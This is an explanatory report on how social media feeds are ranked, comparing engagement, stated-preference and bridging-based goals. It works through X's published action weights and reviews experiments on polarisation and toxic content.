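# Ranking social media feeds by engagement or by agreement across divides

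## What a feed ranker does and why its goal is disputed

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, X or TikTok shows a user who opens it. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so software puts them in order, and the top of the list gets most of the attention. On most large platforms the order depends mainly on predicted engagement, which is whatever users do with a post that the platform can log, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time.

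Critics argue that ranking by engagement favours hostile and divisive posts. Some of them propose bridging-based ranking, which orders content by the approval of people who usually disagree, or by another sign that it builds understanding across a divide. Small-scale versions already exist. X's Community Notes uses one to choose which explanatory notes appear under misleading posts, and the consultation software Polis uses another to find statements that opposed groups agree on. Whether a whole feed should work this way is much less settled.

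### From candidate posts to a ranked list

A feed starts with a pool of candidate posts. For its "For You" feed, X draws them from the accounts a user follows and from a global collection of posts by everyone else. A model then makes predictions about each post for that user, such as the probability that she will reply to it. A formula combines the predictions into a single score (on X, a weighted combination of the probabilities), and the software sorts the posts by score.

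Hardly any large feed runs on engagement alone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes a core sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Many of those terms concern quality, and platforms use them to push down spam, clickbait and posts that a classifier labels toxic. "Engagement-based ranking" therefore means that engagement predictions dominate the score.

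Someone has to decide what the model should predict, and that decision amounts to choosing a goal. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first, but in the long term more users kept coming back. Although both targets were forms of engagement, the switch also changed what creators produced, by giving them a reason to make longer videos.

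The effect is larger when the goals differ in kind. Suppose four posts compete for the top place in one user's feed (the numbers are invented):

| Post | Chance that the user reacts | Chance that she would say "more like this" | Approval on the left / right | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the other party | 12% | 30% | 70% / 5% | 40 minutes |
| A friend's holiday photographs | 6% | 60% | 40% / 42% | 5 hours |
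| Plain account of a new housing law | 4% | 45% | 55% / 50% | 2 hours |
| Football score | 5% | 35% | 30% / 33% | 5 minutes |

Even if the software's predictions were perfectly accurate, the user would see a different feed under each of four sorting rules. Sorting by the chance of a reaction puts the insult first, while sorting by what the user would say she wants puts the photographs first. If a post's score is the lower of its two approval rates, the housing post comes first with 50% and the insult comes last with 5%. Sorting by newest puts the football score first.

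### Three goals and a baseline

Platforms have strong reasons to rank by engagement. Data on behaviour is plentiful, costs nothing to collect and reflects what people do when nobody is asking them questions. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users on a platform longer and brings them back more often than showing posts in chronological order. In economic terms, the ranker relies on revealed preference, treating a click as evidence that the user wanted the post.

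Engagement may not be good evidence of what users want to see. People slow down to look at a car crash, but few want to see more crashes. This doubt has led to interest in stated preference, meaning what users say they want to see when asked. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 users of Twitter (now X) about individual tweets from their own feeds, including whether they wanted to see tweets like that one. A platform cannot ask about every post, so it surveys a small sample and trains a model to predict the remaining answers. These predictions can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ranking by stated preference may be good in principle, but with today's surveys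 it relies on a noisy signal.

The narrow form of bridging is diverse approval, which requires each of several opposed groups to approve of an item. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built one version by having a language model rate how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would seem to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. The lower of the two ratings became the post's score, so a high rating for one side could not make up for a low rating for the other. Looser forms rely on signs such as compassion or reasoning in the text itself. Prosocial ranking is the wider term for any ranking meant to improve relations or make discussion better informed, including by adding reliable news to a feed.

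Engagement and stated preference both concern the individual user, while bridging concerns relations between groups. A feed ranked for bridging can therefore show a user a post she would neither click on nor ask for, and much of the dispute about bridging's legitimacy stems from this.

Many studies compare these rankings with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This baseline is useful because it already reflects the user's choice of whom to follow. If a ranked feed is angrier than the chronological one, that choice cannot be the whole explanation. But the baseline is not neutral, because it favors accounts that post constantly. The "chronological" feeds in companies' long-running tests also tend to keep some quality filters, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the ordinary feeds they are compared with use much besides engagement predictions,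 so these tests do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

### Measuring dislike across party lines

Polarisation can mean that people's policy positions have moved apart, but most experiments on feeds measure affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other side. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate a group. Someone who rates her own party's voters 80 and the other party's voters 30 has a gap of 50 degrees. The gap falls to 45 if she warms to the other party's voters and rates them 35, but also if she instead cools towards her own party's voters and rates them 75, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean more goodwill towards the other side.

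The gap also doesn't measure disagreement about policy. Two people who disagree about abortion, taxes and immigration can rate each other's party at 60, and two who agree on nearly everything can rate each other's party at 10.

It is also uncertain how much the gap matters for politics. Many scholars connect it with intolerance and weaker support for democratic norms, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that others find limited evidence of a link to undemocratic attitudes or political violence. Their experiment changed thermometer ratings but did not detectably change support for partisan violence.

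### What 0.03 standard deviations means

Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They compared five alternative rankings with a control group, in a study of 9,386 people. Taken together, the new rankings were found to lower an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers in this field often use standard deviations, which measure how widely people differ from one another, to report results.

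A shift of 0.03 standard deviations is roughly one degree of the thermometer gap. The average gap in the study was about 40 degrees and the standard deviation about 35, so someone one standard deviation below the average had a gap of 5 degrees and someone one above it had a gap of 75. The conversion is approximate because the index also includes questions about how comfortable people are with friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.48 degrees, with a margin of error that just includes zero, but the change in the whole index was statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves a person in the middle past about one other person in a hundred.

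The 1.5-degree fall is small, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue, including in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it still matters because the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the fall undoes about two and a half years of growth. They also point out that a platform could apply a ranking to everyone and leave it on, whereas one-off treatments such as a quiz or a conversation lower the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees but wear off. Both points are fair, but the comparison with years makes the fall look bigger because the yearly growth is even smaller. The fall is under 4% of the gap itself.

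Effect sizes from different studies can be hard to compare. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, report a shift of two degrees, which Stanford University (2025) equated with three years of change in the US population. That shift is in feelings towards the opposing party alone, whereas the 1.48 degrees reported by Stray and colleagues is a change in the difference between two ratings. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based feed contained 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other side than a chronological one. This figure is not directly comparable with the effect of 0.03, because it is scaled to the variation among posts and the 0.03 is scaled to the variation among people.

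Small effects are hard to detect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimated that the 2024 experiment, with a planned 1,500 or so people per ranking, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The finished study was somewhat more sensitive, but it would probably still have missed an effect of 0.03 standard deviations from any single ranking. An experiment that reports no effect on polarisation may therefore rule out a large effect but not one this small.

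### What counts as better discussion

Quality of discussion has no thermometer of its own, so researchers use several stand-ins.

Researchers often measure hostility in posts. Milli and colleagues asked readers whether the writer of a political tweet was expressing animosity towards their out-group, the political side they don't belong to. They asked the language model GPT-4 the same question and got broadly similar results. Only software is practical for rating millions of posts. Perspective API, a Google service, scores comments for traits such as insult, moral outrage or curiosity. Such classifiers can measure the wrong thing without anyone noticing for a while. Stray and colleagues dropped one for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive comments.

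Accuracy is easiest to judge when a text, such as a Community Note, makes a claim that fact-checkers can check. For a whole feed, researchers may test the readers instead. Stray and colleagues showed participants five recent headlines, some of which the team had altered to be false, and asked which events had really happened. An easier substitute is to measure source quality by counting how many posts come from outlets that professional raters consider reliable. This measure is little help in judging an individual post, and no help if the post is from a private person.

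The Neely index, a survey of users' experiences on social media, measures whether people had a meaningful connection with others on a platform, learned something useful, met something that affected them badly, or saw content they thought was bad for the world in the past two weeks. In the 2024 experiment, this index got worse by 0.038 standard deviations while affective polarisation, or hostility towards opponents, fell. Both changes were very small, and whether they amount to an improvement depends on which outcome one thinks matters more.

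### The argument for rewarding bridges

In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, the technologist Ovadya (2022) argues for changing the goal of feed rankers. He reasons that attention is scarce and that rankers distribute a great deal of it. Because attention brings money, status and power, anyone who wants those things, including politicians and journalists, has a reason to make whatever a ranker favours. Ovadya therefore considers a ranker's effect on what people write next more important than its choice among existing posts.

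Ovadya argues that people pay attention to warnings that a malevolent enemy threatens their family, whether or not the warnings are true. Divisive and sensational posts draw engagement, so the ranker places them higher. The people who post them benefit and others copy them, while careful work is ranked too low to be seen. Since any ranking rewards somebody, Ovadya concludes that it should reward those who bridge divides. If one article on immigration is likely to leave readers ranting and another is likely to help each camp understand the other, ranking only by engagement will probably put the first on top, while a bridging ranker would put the second there.

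In 2023, Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended this account from feeds to anything that allocates attention, including Polis and the human facilitator who decides who speaks next in a citizens' assembly. They want to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate, but they don't want to end conflict or move everyone to the centre. It would count as a success if two neighbours still disagreed about immigration after an argument but could each give the other's reasons. Showing people more posts from the other side would not count by itself, because there is evidence that this can deepen hostility.

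Some objections concern the aim of bridging. If left and right share a prejudice against a minority, a post that voices it would win approval from both. Bitter conflict has sometimes driven social change that polite discussion did not. Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging could stifle activism, and would like representative panels of citizens to decide what rankers reward.

Other objections are factual, because the argument depends on several claims that could turn out false. One is that engagement-based ranking shows users more divisive posts than their own choice of accounts would. Ovadya notes that researchers disagree about how far current systems foment division, and says that his report assumes the choice of ranking matters. He also observes that WhatsApp and text messages, which arrive in chronological order, share many of the problems of social media in Kenya, India and Brazil.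 He reasonably concludes that abolishing engagement ranking would not be enough, but the example also suggests that much of the trouble arises without a ranker.

Seeing divisive posts must also meaningfully change how people feel about the other side. Software must be able to detect approval across a divide, and the posts that earn it must build some understanding; holiday photographs may earn approval without doing so. Platforms must be able to bear any cost. Creators must notice the new reward and change what they make. Ovadya's case depends most on this last claim, but an experiment on a few thousand volunteers can hardly test it, because a creator with a large audience would barely notice the difference.

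## How an engagement score is computed

X's For You feed is the best available example of an engagement score, because no other major social network has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X released new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to do so again every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. Researchers told Engadget that the January code did little to help people understand how X works. On 13 August X published the working weights that set how much each predicted action counts, which the earlier releases had lacked. The fullest account of these weights is Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report whose title means "copying a link is worth 40 times a like".

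### How a post gets its score

When a user opens the feed, X's software collects a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts she follows. Two more, Phoenix and SimClusters, search everyone else's posts for ones that might suit her. The software then discards duplicates, posts she has already seen, and posts by accounts she has blocked or muted.

The remaining posts go to a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots. Its inputs include the user's recent activity and a profile of her that it has learned over time. For each post, it outputs the probability that she will take each of a list of actions, such as liking, replying to or reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions per post. The model scores each post independently of the others, so the software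 can reuse the scores if she refreshes the feed within three minutes.

The model does not settle how much a reply is worth compared with a like. X's engineers do that, by choosing a weight for each action:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … and so on through the list

Machine Learning At Scale, an engineering newsletter, found a hand-tuned sum of 22 weighted actions in the May 2026 version of X's code. The newsletter's author had assumed that X no longer used one.

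Suppose the feed is ranking two posts for one user. In the first, a stranger sneers at the other party's voters, and in the second, an account she follows explains a new bus timetable. The weights below are X's from August 2026, and the probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Sneer: chance | Sneer: adds | Timetable: chance | Timetable: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 | 6% | 0.030 |
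| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.200 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.25% | −0.108 | 0.05% | −0.022 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | 0.1% | −0.059 | 0.01% | −0.006 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.001% | −0.002 |
| Total | | | 0.110 | | 0.120 |

On the first four rows alone, the sneer scores 0.300 and the timetable 0.150. The last three rows subtract 0.190 from the sneer's score but only 0.030 from the timetable's, so the timetable ranks narrowly higher, by 0.120 to 0.110. Someone who assumed that X ranks posts by likes, replies and shares alone would predict the wrong order.

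However, the penalty depends on the viewer. If this user were as unlikely to object to the sneer as to the timetable, the sneer would score 0.270 and rank first by a wide margin. Negative weights keep a sneer away from people it would annoy, but not from people who would enjoy it, most of whom are presumably on the author's side. Under diverse approval, by contrast, the other side's dislike would count against the sneer in everybody's feed.

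X also assigns a weight of 5 to quoting a post or sending it by direct message, 4 to following the author, 2 to an ordinary share, 0.4 to clicking on the post, 0.2 to following an external link, 0.05 to opening a photograph or video, and −31.2 to blocking the author. Each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004, so ten seconds would add 0.04, as much as the sneer's 8% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that such calculations may not match the actual scores, because the model may rescale its predictions.

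### What the large negative weights mean

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Soon after the August release, people were claiming that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) invited a similar misreading by describing the weights as points "per action". According to Antipov, X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this.

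X also explained why the negative weights are so large. The probability of a report is on average less than a thousandth of that of a like, so with a small weight it would have no visible effect on the score. Even with a weight 468 times as large as the like term's, the report term on average subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

The same comments address the fear that an organised group could bury a post by reporting it. X says that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, and that it mainly changes what people with similar behaviour see. Reports from a group that shares a link to the post in a chat should therefore have little effect on its score. Mass reports could still affect moderation or the data X uses to train the model, so *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly does not conclude that they are harmless.

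These signals may not count as engagement. Cunningham and colleagues class "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting as user controls, separate from engagement. Their workshop found that few people use these controls, but that their use agrees well with quality ratings and survey answers. On that view, it makes sense to weight the signals heavily, because they are rare but informative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 formula because users could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. It added that clearer controls would be far better.

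### Adjustments after the sum

X's software adjusts the scores in several ways before anyone sees the feed. It moves totals below zero into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps those posts in order but below all the others. This also ensures that later discounts lower these scores, because multiplying a negative score by a discount such as 0.75 would raise it.

To help newcomers, the software can then lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. Next, it lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author: the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ for the author's nth post, so the share never drops below a quarter.

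Posts by accounts that the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. That lowers the sneer's score from 0.110 to 0.082. For the user who would not object to it, the score falls from 0.270 to 0.203, still well above the timetable's 0.120. Replies and reposts by followed accounts also lose a quarter of their score, so only original posts from accounts the user follows keep their full score.

A last step adds variety among roughly the top 150 posts. It uses a determinantal point process, a statistical method for choosing posts that score well but differ from one another. The software keeps 50 posts, checks whether each is allowed to appear, and shows about 35, with advertisements between them.

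None of the adjustments to the score accounts for hostility. X handles that in a separate check on whether a post may appear, using labels for spam, abuse, hateful or violent speech and much else. X stops recommending some labelled posts to strangers but leaves them visible to the author's followers. The sneer might never reach this user if a classifier labelled it abusive, but partisan contempt often doesn't break the rules.

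X applies one bonus within the sum, raising the reply weight on original posts from 5 to 20 when the poster and the user follow each other. If they did, the timetable post's score would rise from 0.120 to 0.270. The sneer's score would rise more, from 0.110 to 0.710, because the weight is multiplied by the chance of a reply and the sneer is four times as likely to get one. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls the bonus a bet on conversation, but the reply term ignores tone, so the bonus also favors posts likely to start quarrels.

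### How the weights have changed

X adjusts its weights often. By early December 2026, people who follow each release of the code put the weight of a like at about 0.71 and that of "not interested" at −55.7. Muting, blocking, reporting and copying a link kept their August weights. The penalty for "not interested" had grown, but it fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times, because the weight of a like had grown proportionally more. With the two new weights and the others unchanged, the sneer would score 0.095 before the discount for strangers, and the timetable 0.126.

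Twitter first published its code in March 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the weights used then for likes and replies, Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the weights for negative reactions, and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* lists most of the others.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
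|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 between people who follow each other |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | no weight reported |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 | no weight reported |
| Opening the conversation and liking or replying | 11 | no weight reported |
| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | 10 | no weight reported |
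| Watching half of a video | 0.005 | no weight reported |
| Copying the link | no weight reported | 20 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | −43.2 "not interested", −58.8 mute, −31.2 block |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Accounts of the 2023 weights differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, lists a reply as equal to 27 retweets, twice the figure in the table. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter changed the file once soon after publishing it, so the higher figure probably comes from the first version. Social Media Today reports that the 2023 release was only partial and that the company did not keep it up to date, despite Musk's promises.

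In 2023 the largest reward went to posts whose authors were likely to engage with the replies. In 2026 the largest rewards go to posts that people are likely to share by copying the link, and to posts likely to start a conversation between people who follow each other. Comparing individual weights across the two years is less reliable, because a weight makes sense only alongside the probabilities it multiplies, and X has replaced the model that produces them. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell from the weights how much each action matters in the average feed. The August release included synthetic data, so anyone can repeat the arithmetic above, but not with the predictions for a real user.

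Facebook made a similar choice in 2018, when it reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021 show the point system the company used to judge its success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, whether it was kind or furious. The company multiplied these points by a factor that depended on how the people knew each other.

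In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Two other platforms at their workshop also had modified rankings for political and health content. Meta's *Ranking and Content* now describes Facebook's feed more generally, as a system that considers thousands of signals to predict what each user will find most interesting.

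No platform has a settled method for choosing weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company might want the weights that keep the most users over the long run, but finding them would take many large, long experiments, and in practice a company can test only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are more plentiful but misleading, because people who reply a lot differ in many other ways from people who do not. X seems to adjust its weights by hand. It raised the weight on "not interested" by exactly 10% in late September 2026 and again in mid-October.

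### The case for ranking by engagement

Data on behaviour is personal, as well as plentiful and free. Meta describes likes, shares and comments as information that people give it directly. No panel of experts could know that the bus timetable matters to people on one side of a city and bores those on the other. A ranker that learns from such data can serve people with unusual tastes as readily as those with common ones, and nobody at the company has to approve of those tastes.

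Defenders also argue that because users can leave a platform whenever they like, returning to it reflects their judgement of the feed as a whole, even if a single click is weak evidence. The workshop's evidence comes from several platforms that had kept groups of users on a roughly chronological feed. Those users spent less time on the platform and returned less often, and both effects lasted for months or years.

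Cunningham and colleagues support this with figures that are already public:

- In a Facebook experiment from 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days on a partly chronological feed and was still falling when the test ended.
- In experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.
- Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

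These effects are large by industry standards. But all three are measures of time spent or posts seen, so the public evidence for the claim about returning users comes mostly from statements by the platforms' own staff. The tests also measured only the people reading the feeds, not the people whose posts they read or the friends they talked to.

A chronological feed can show more poor content than a ranked one. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. These results are fair evidence against the idea that switching off the ranker would solve the problem. They are weaker evidence for ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds also used terms that pushed poor content down.

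### What platforms add to engagement

The workshop's 18 participants, most of them from the industry, spent a day debating 20 propositions. They agreed that some kinds of engagement better predict whether users will return. Actions that take effort or show intent tend to be more valuable. For example, a long comment is worth more than a short one, a repost with text more than a bare repost, and following an author or saving a post more than a passing click. X's low weight on likes fits this pattern, although X also uses weights to compensate for how rare an action is.

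Many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tend to be lower quality. They thought this was especially true of political and health content, and of posts that spread through long chains of resharing. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

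Cunningham and colleagues point out that a conflict between engagement and quality is hard to establish from feed data. If a ranker rewards both, an unengaging post gets into the feed only if its quality is high, and a low-quality post only if it is very engaging. Engagement and quality will then seem opposed among the posts that users see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool. Participants felt they had enough other evidence to believe in the conflict, but much of that evidence is internal to the companies.

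Two experiments suggest that a platform can gain engagement in the long run by giving some up at first. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse test, removing many quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

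Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. After a test that short, YouTube would probably have rejected its change, and Facebook would probably have approved removing its quality terms. A company that wants only engagement can therefore end up with less of it by trusting early results. The evidence is thin, because the YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a business book and the two-year Facebook result comes from a journalist's book about the company. But the two cases agree with each other and with the workshop's general view that quality terms often help keep users over the long term.

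Cunningham and colleagues similarly conclude that adding users' survey answers about individual posts to a ranking can bring more people back than engagement predictions alone. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. Several had also measured how varied the people engaging with a post were, and generally found that more varied support went with higher quality. The group is not neutral, since it says at the outset that it sees much unrealised potential in signals of this kind, but it does not propose discarding engagement.

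The workshop's participants were much less hopeful about changing how people think or feel. They reported that a new ranking can change, for example, how often users say they have experienced harassment, but that effects on satisfaction, well-being or polarisation are rarely large enough for a typical experiment to measure.

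## What engagement ranking does to feeds and to opinions

A ranker could fill a feed with hostile posts without changing what anyone believes. Researchers can find out what a ranker shows by comparing two feeds on the same day, and the results for Twitter are fairly clear. Measuring how the feed affects people requires experiments that last weeks or months, and their results are harder to reconcile.

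### What Twitter's ranker selected

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Because everyone rated tweets from both of their own feeds, differences between people could not distort the comparison.

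Of the political tweets in the ranked feeds, 62% expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feeds. Animosity towards an out-group appeared in 46%, against 38%. The ranker therefore made hostile political tweets about a fifth more common, but most of the hostility would have been there without it, because it came from accounts that the participants followed. (Some of them may have found those accounts through the ranker in the first place.)

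The tweets also affected their readers, at least briefly. People felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets than after the chronological ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. The ranked feed made people feel more of every emotion, including anger and happiness. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that contented users come back.

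Tweets from the other side made up 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feeds and 11% in the chronological ones, while the share from the user's own side barely differed (50% and 48%). The ranker therefore did not confine users to an echo chamber, though the ranked feeds did contain angrier tweets.

Participants liked tweets in the engagement-ranked feed slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, so at least for political tweets, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

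The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, although most of the political results held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. A bigger limitation is that users answered the questions right after reading each tweet. Someone who felt worse about Republicans after reading an angry tweet may no longer have felt that way a few hours later.

### What users would have chosen instead

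Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by stated preference. Each participant had rated about twenty tweets, saying for each whether she wanted to see more like it, and the feed showed the ten she rated highest. If she said yes to seven, had no opinion on eight and said no to five, the feed would contain the seven and three of the eight, picked at random.

The tweets in this feed were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed, and fewer of them expressed animosity. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers evidently rejected insults to their own side more readily than insults to their opponents. The new feed also didn't measurably improve how readers felt about either side, compared with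 the engagement-based feed.

Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people a calmer feed that mostly agrees with them. The researchers reduced this risk by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random. The three remaining places went to the least hostile of the eight "no opinion" tweets, and every tweet the reader had asked for kept its place. The feed then contained far fewer hostile tweets without tilting further towards the reader's own side.

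Both versions are simulations on a tiny pool of posts, half of which Twitter's ranker had already selected. A real platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side, and users might welcome them.

### Whether hostility draws engagement

The audit shows that Twitter's ranker selected hostile tweets, but not that hostility made them engaging. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this by hiding hostile posts. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded what they did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them, without notice. The extension hid anything that a classifier predicted at least three in ten human raters would call toxic, which was 7% of posts, comments and replies.

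People who saw less toxic text used the platforms less. An index of nine kinds of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, where the effect was strongest, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Their own posts and comments also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

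One objection is that removing any 7% of posts might make a feed duller. The researchers answer that another experiment changed Facebook feeds considerably without reducing the time people spent there. Their separate survey experiment with 4,120 people is better evidence. Respondents who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them nothing.

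The survey also asked how much money people would want for reading more posts of the same kind. They seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, though the evidence for this is weak, and no more for a profane post. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from posts its users would rather not have seen, because it earns money from each visit whether or not the visitor enjoys it.

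*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names. In the trial with the larger intervention, which began in November 2023, a filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but people visited, read and posted as much as before and wrote just as many offensive posts. The trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations, so they should have detected a change the size of the one on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

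The difference may be due to how much there was to remove. Nextdoor's filter used a much stricter definition of toxic text, a score of 0.7 instead of 0.3. The earlier trial concerned comments that other members had reported, and the average user saw only about two of these in a month, among more than 300 comments. Neighbours may also behave differently from strangers. Hostility may not drive engagement equally everywhere.

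The other study, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), hid toxic posts from some of its 664 participants for six weeks. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, possibly partly because of loneliness. The result is surprising and the sample is fairly small, but it is a reason not to assume that less toxicity benefits readers.

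The largest experiment took place in India. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a video platform similar to TikTok that ranks posts to maximise the time people spend there. For 2 million users, the platform replaced this ranking with randomly chosen posts. These users saw 27% fewer toxic posts in a month, partly because they spent 35% less time on the platform. By Kalra's averages, toxic posts fell from about 7.7% of what people viewed to about 6.5%.

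That average combines two opposite changes. The random feed roughly halved the number of toxic posts seen by users who had previously seen the most, but those who had previously seen the fewest got 13 a month instead of 10. The ranker had been showing more hateful posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who did not, much as X's negative weights keep sneering posts away from people they would annoy. When the random feed showed users fewer toxic posts, they also became 18% more likely to share each one they saw.

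### The experiments with Meta in 2020

For several years the best evidence on opinions came from experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 US election and published in 2023. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation over policy, or political knowledge.

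Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This did not change their political attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* But Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes the project's independent rapporteur as reporting that people without reshares knew less about politics, presumably because reshares had carried much of their news.

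*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo-chamber theory on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics, which cut these sources' share of what users saw from 54% to 36%. Posts from the other side rose from 21% to 28%, and politically mixed or neutral sources filled the rest of the gap.

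None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. For affective polarisation, they put the smallest detectable effect at 0.019, which is below the 0.03 that Stray and colleagues later found with rankings designed to reduce hostility. A lack of statistical power is therefore unlikely to explain this result.

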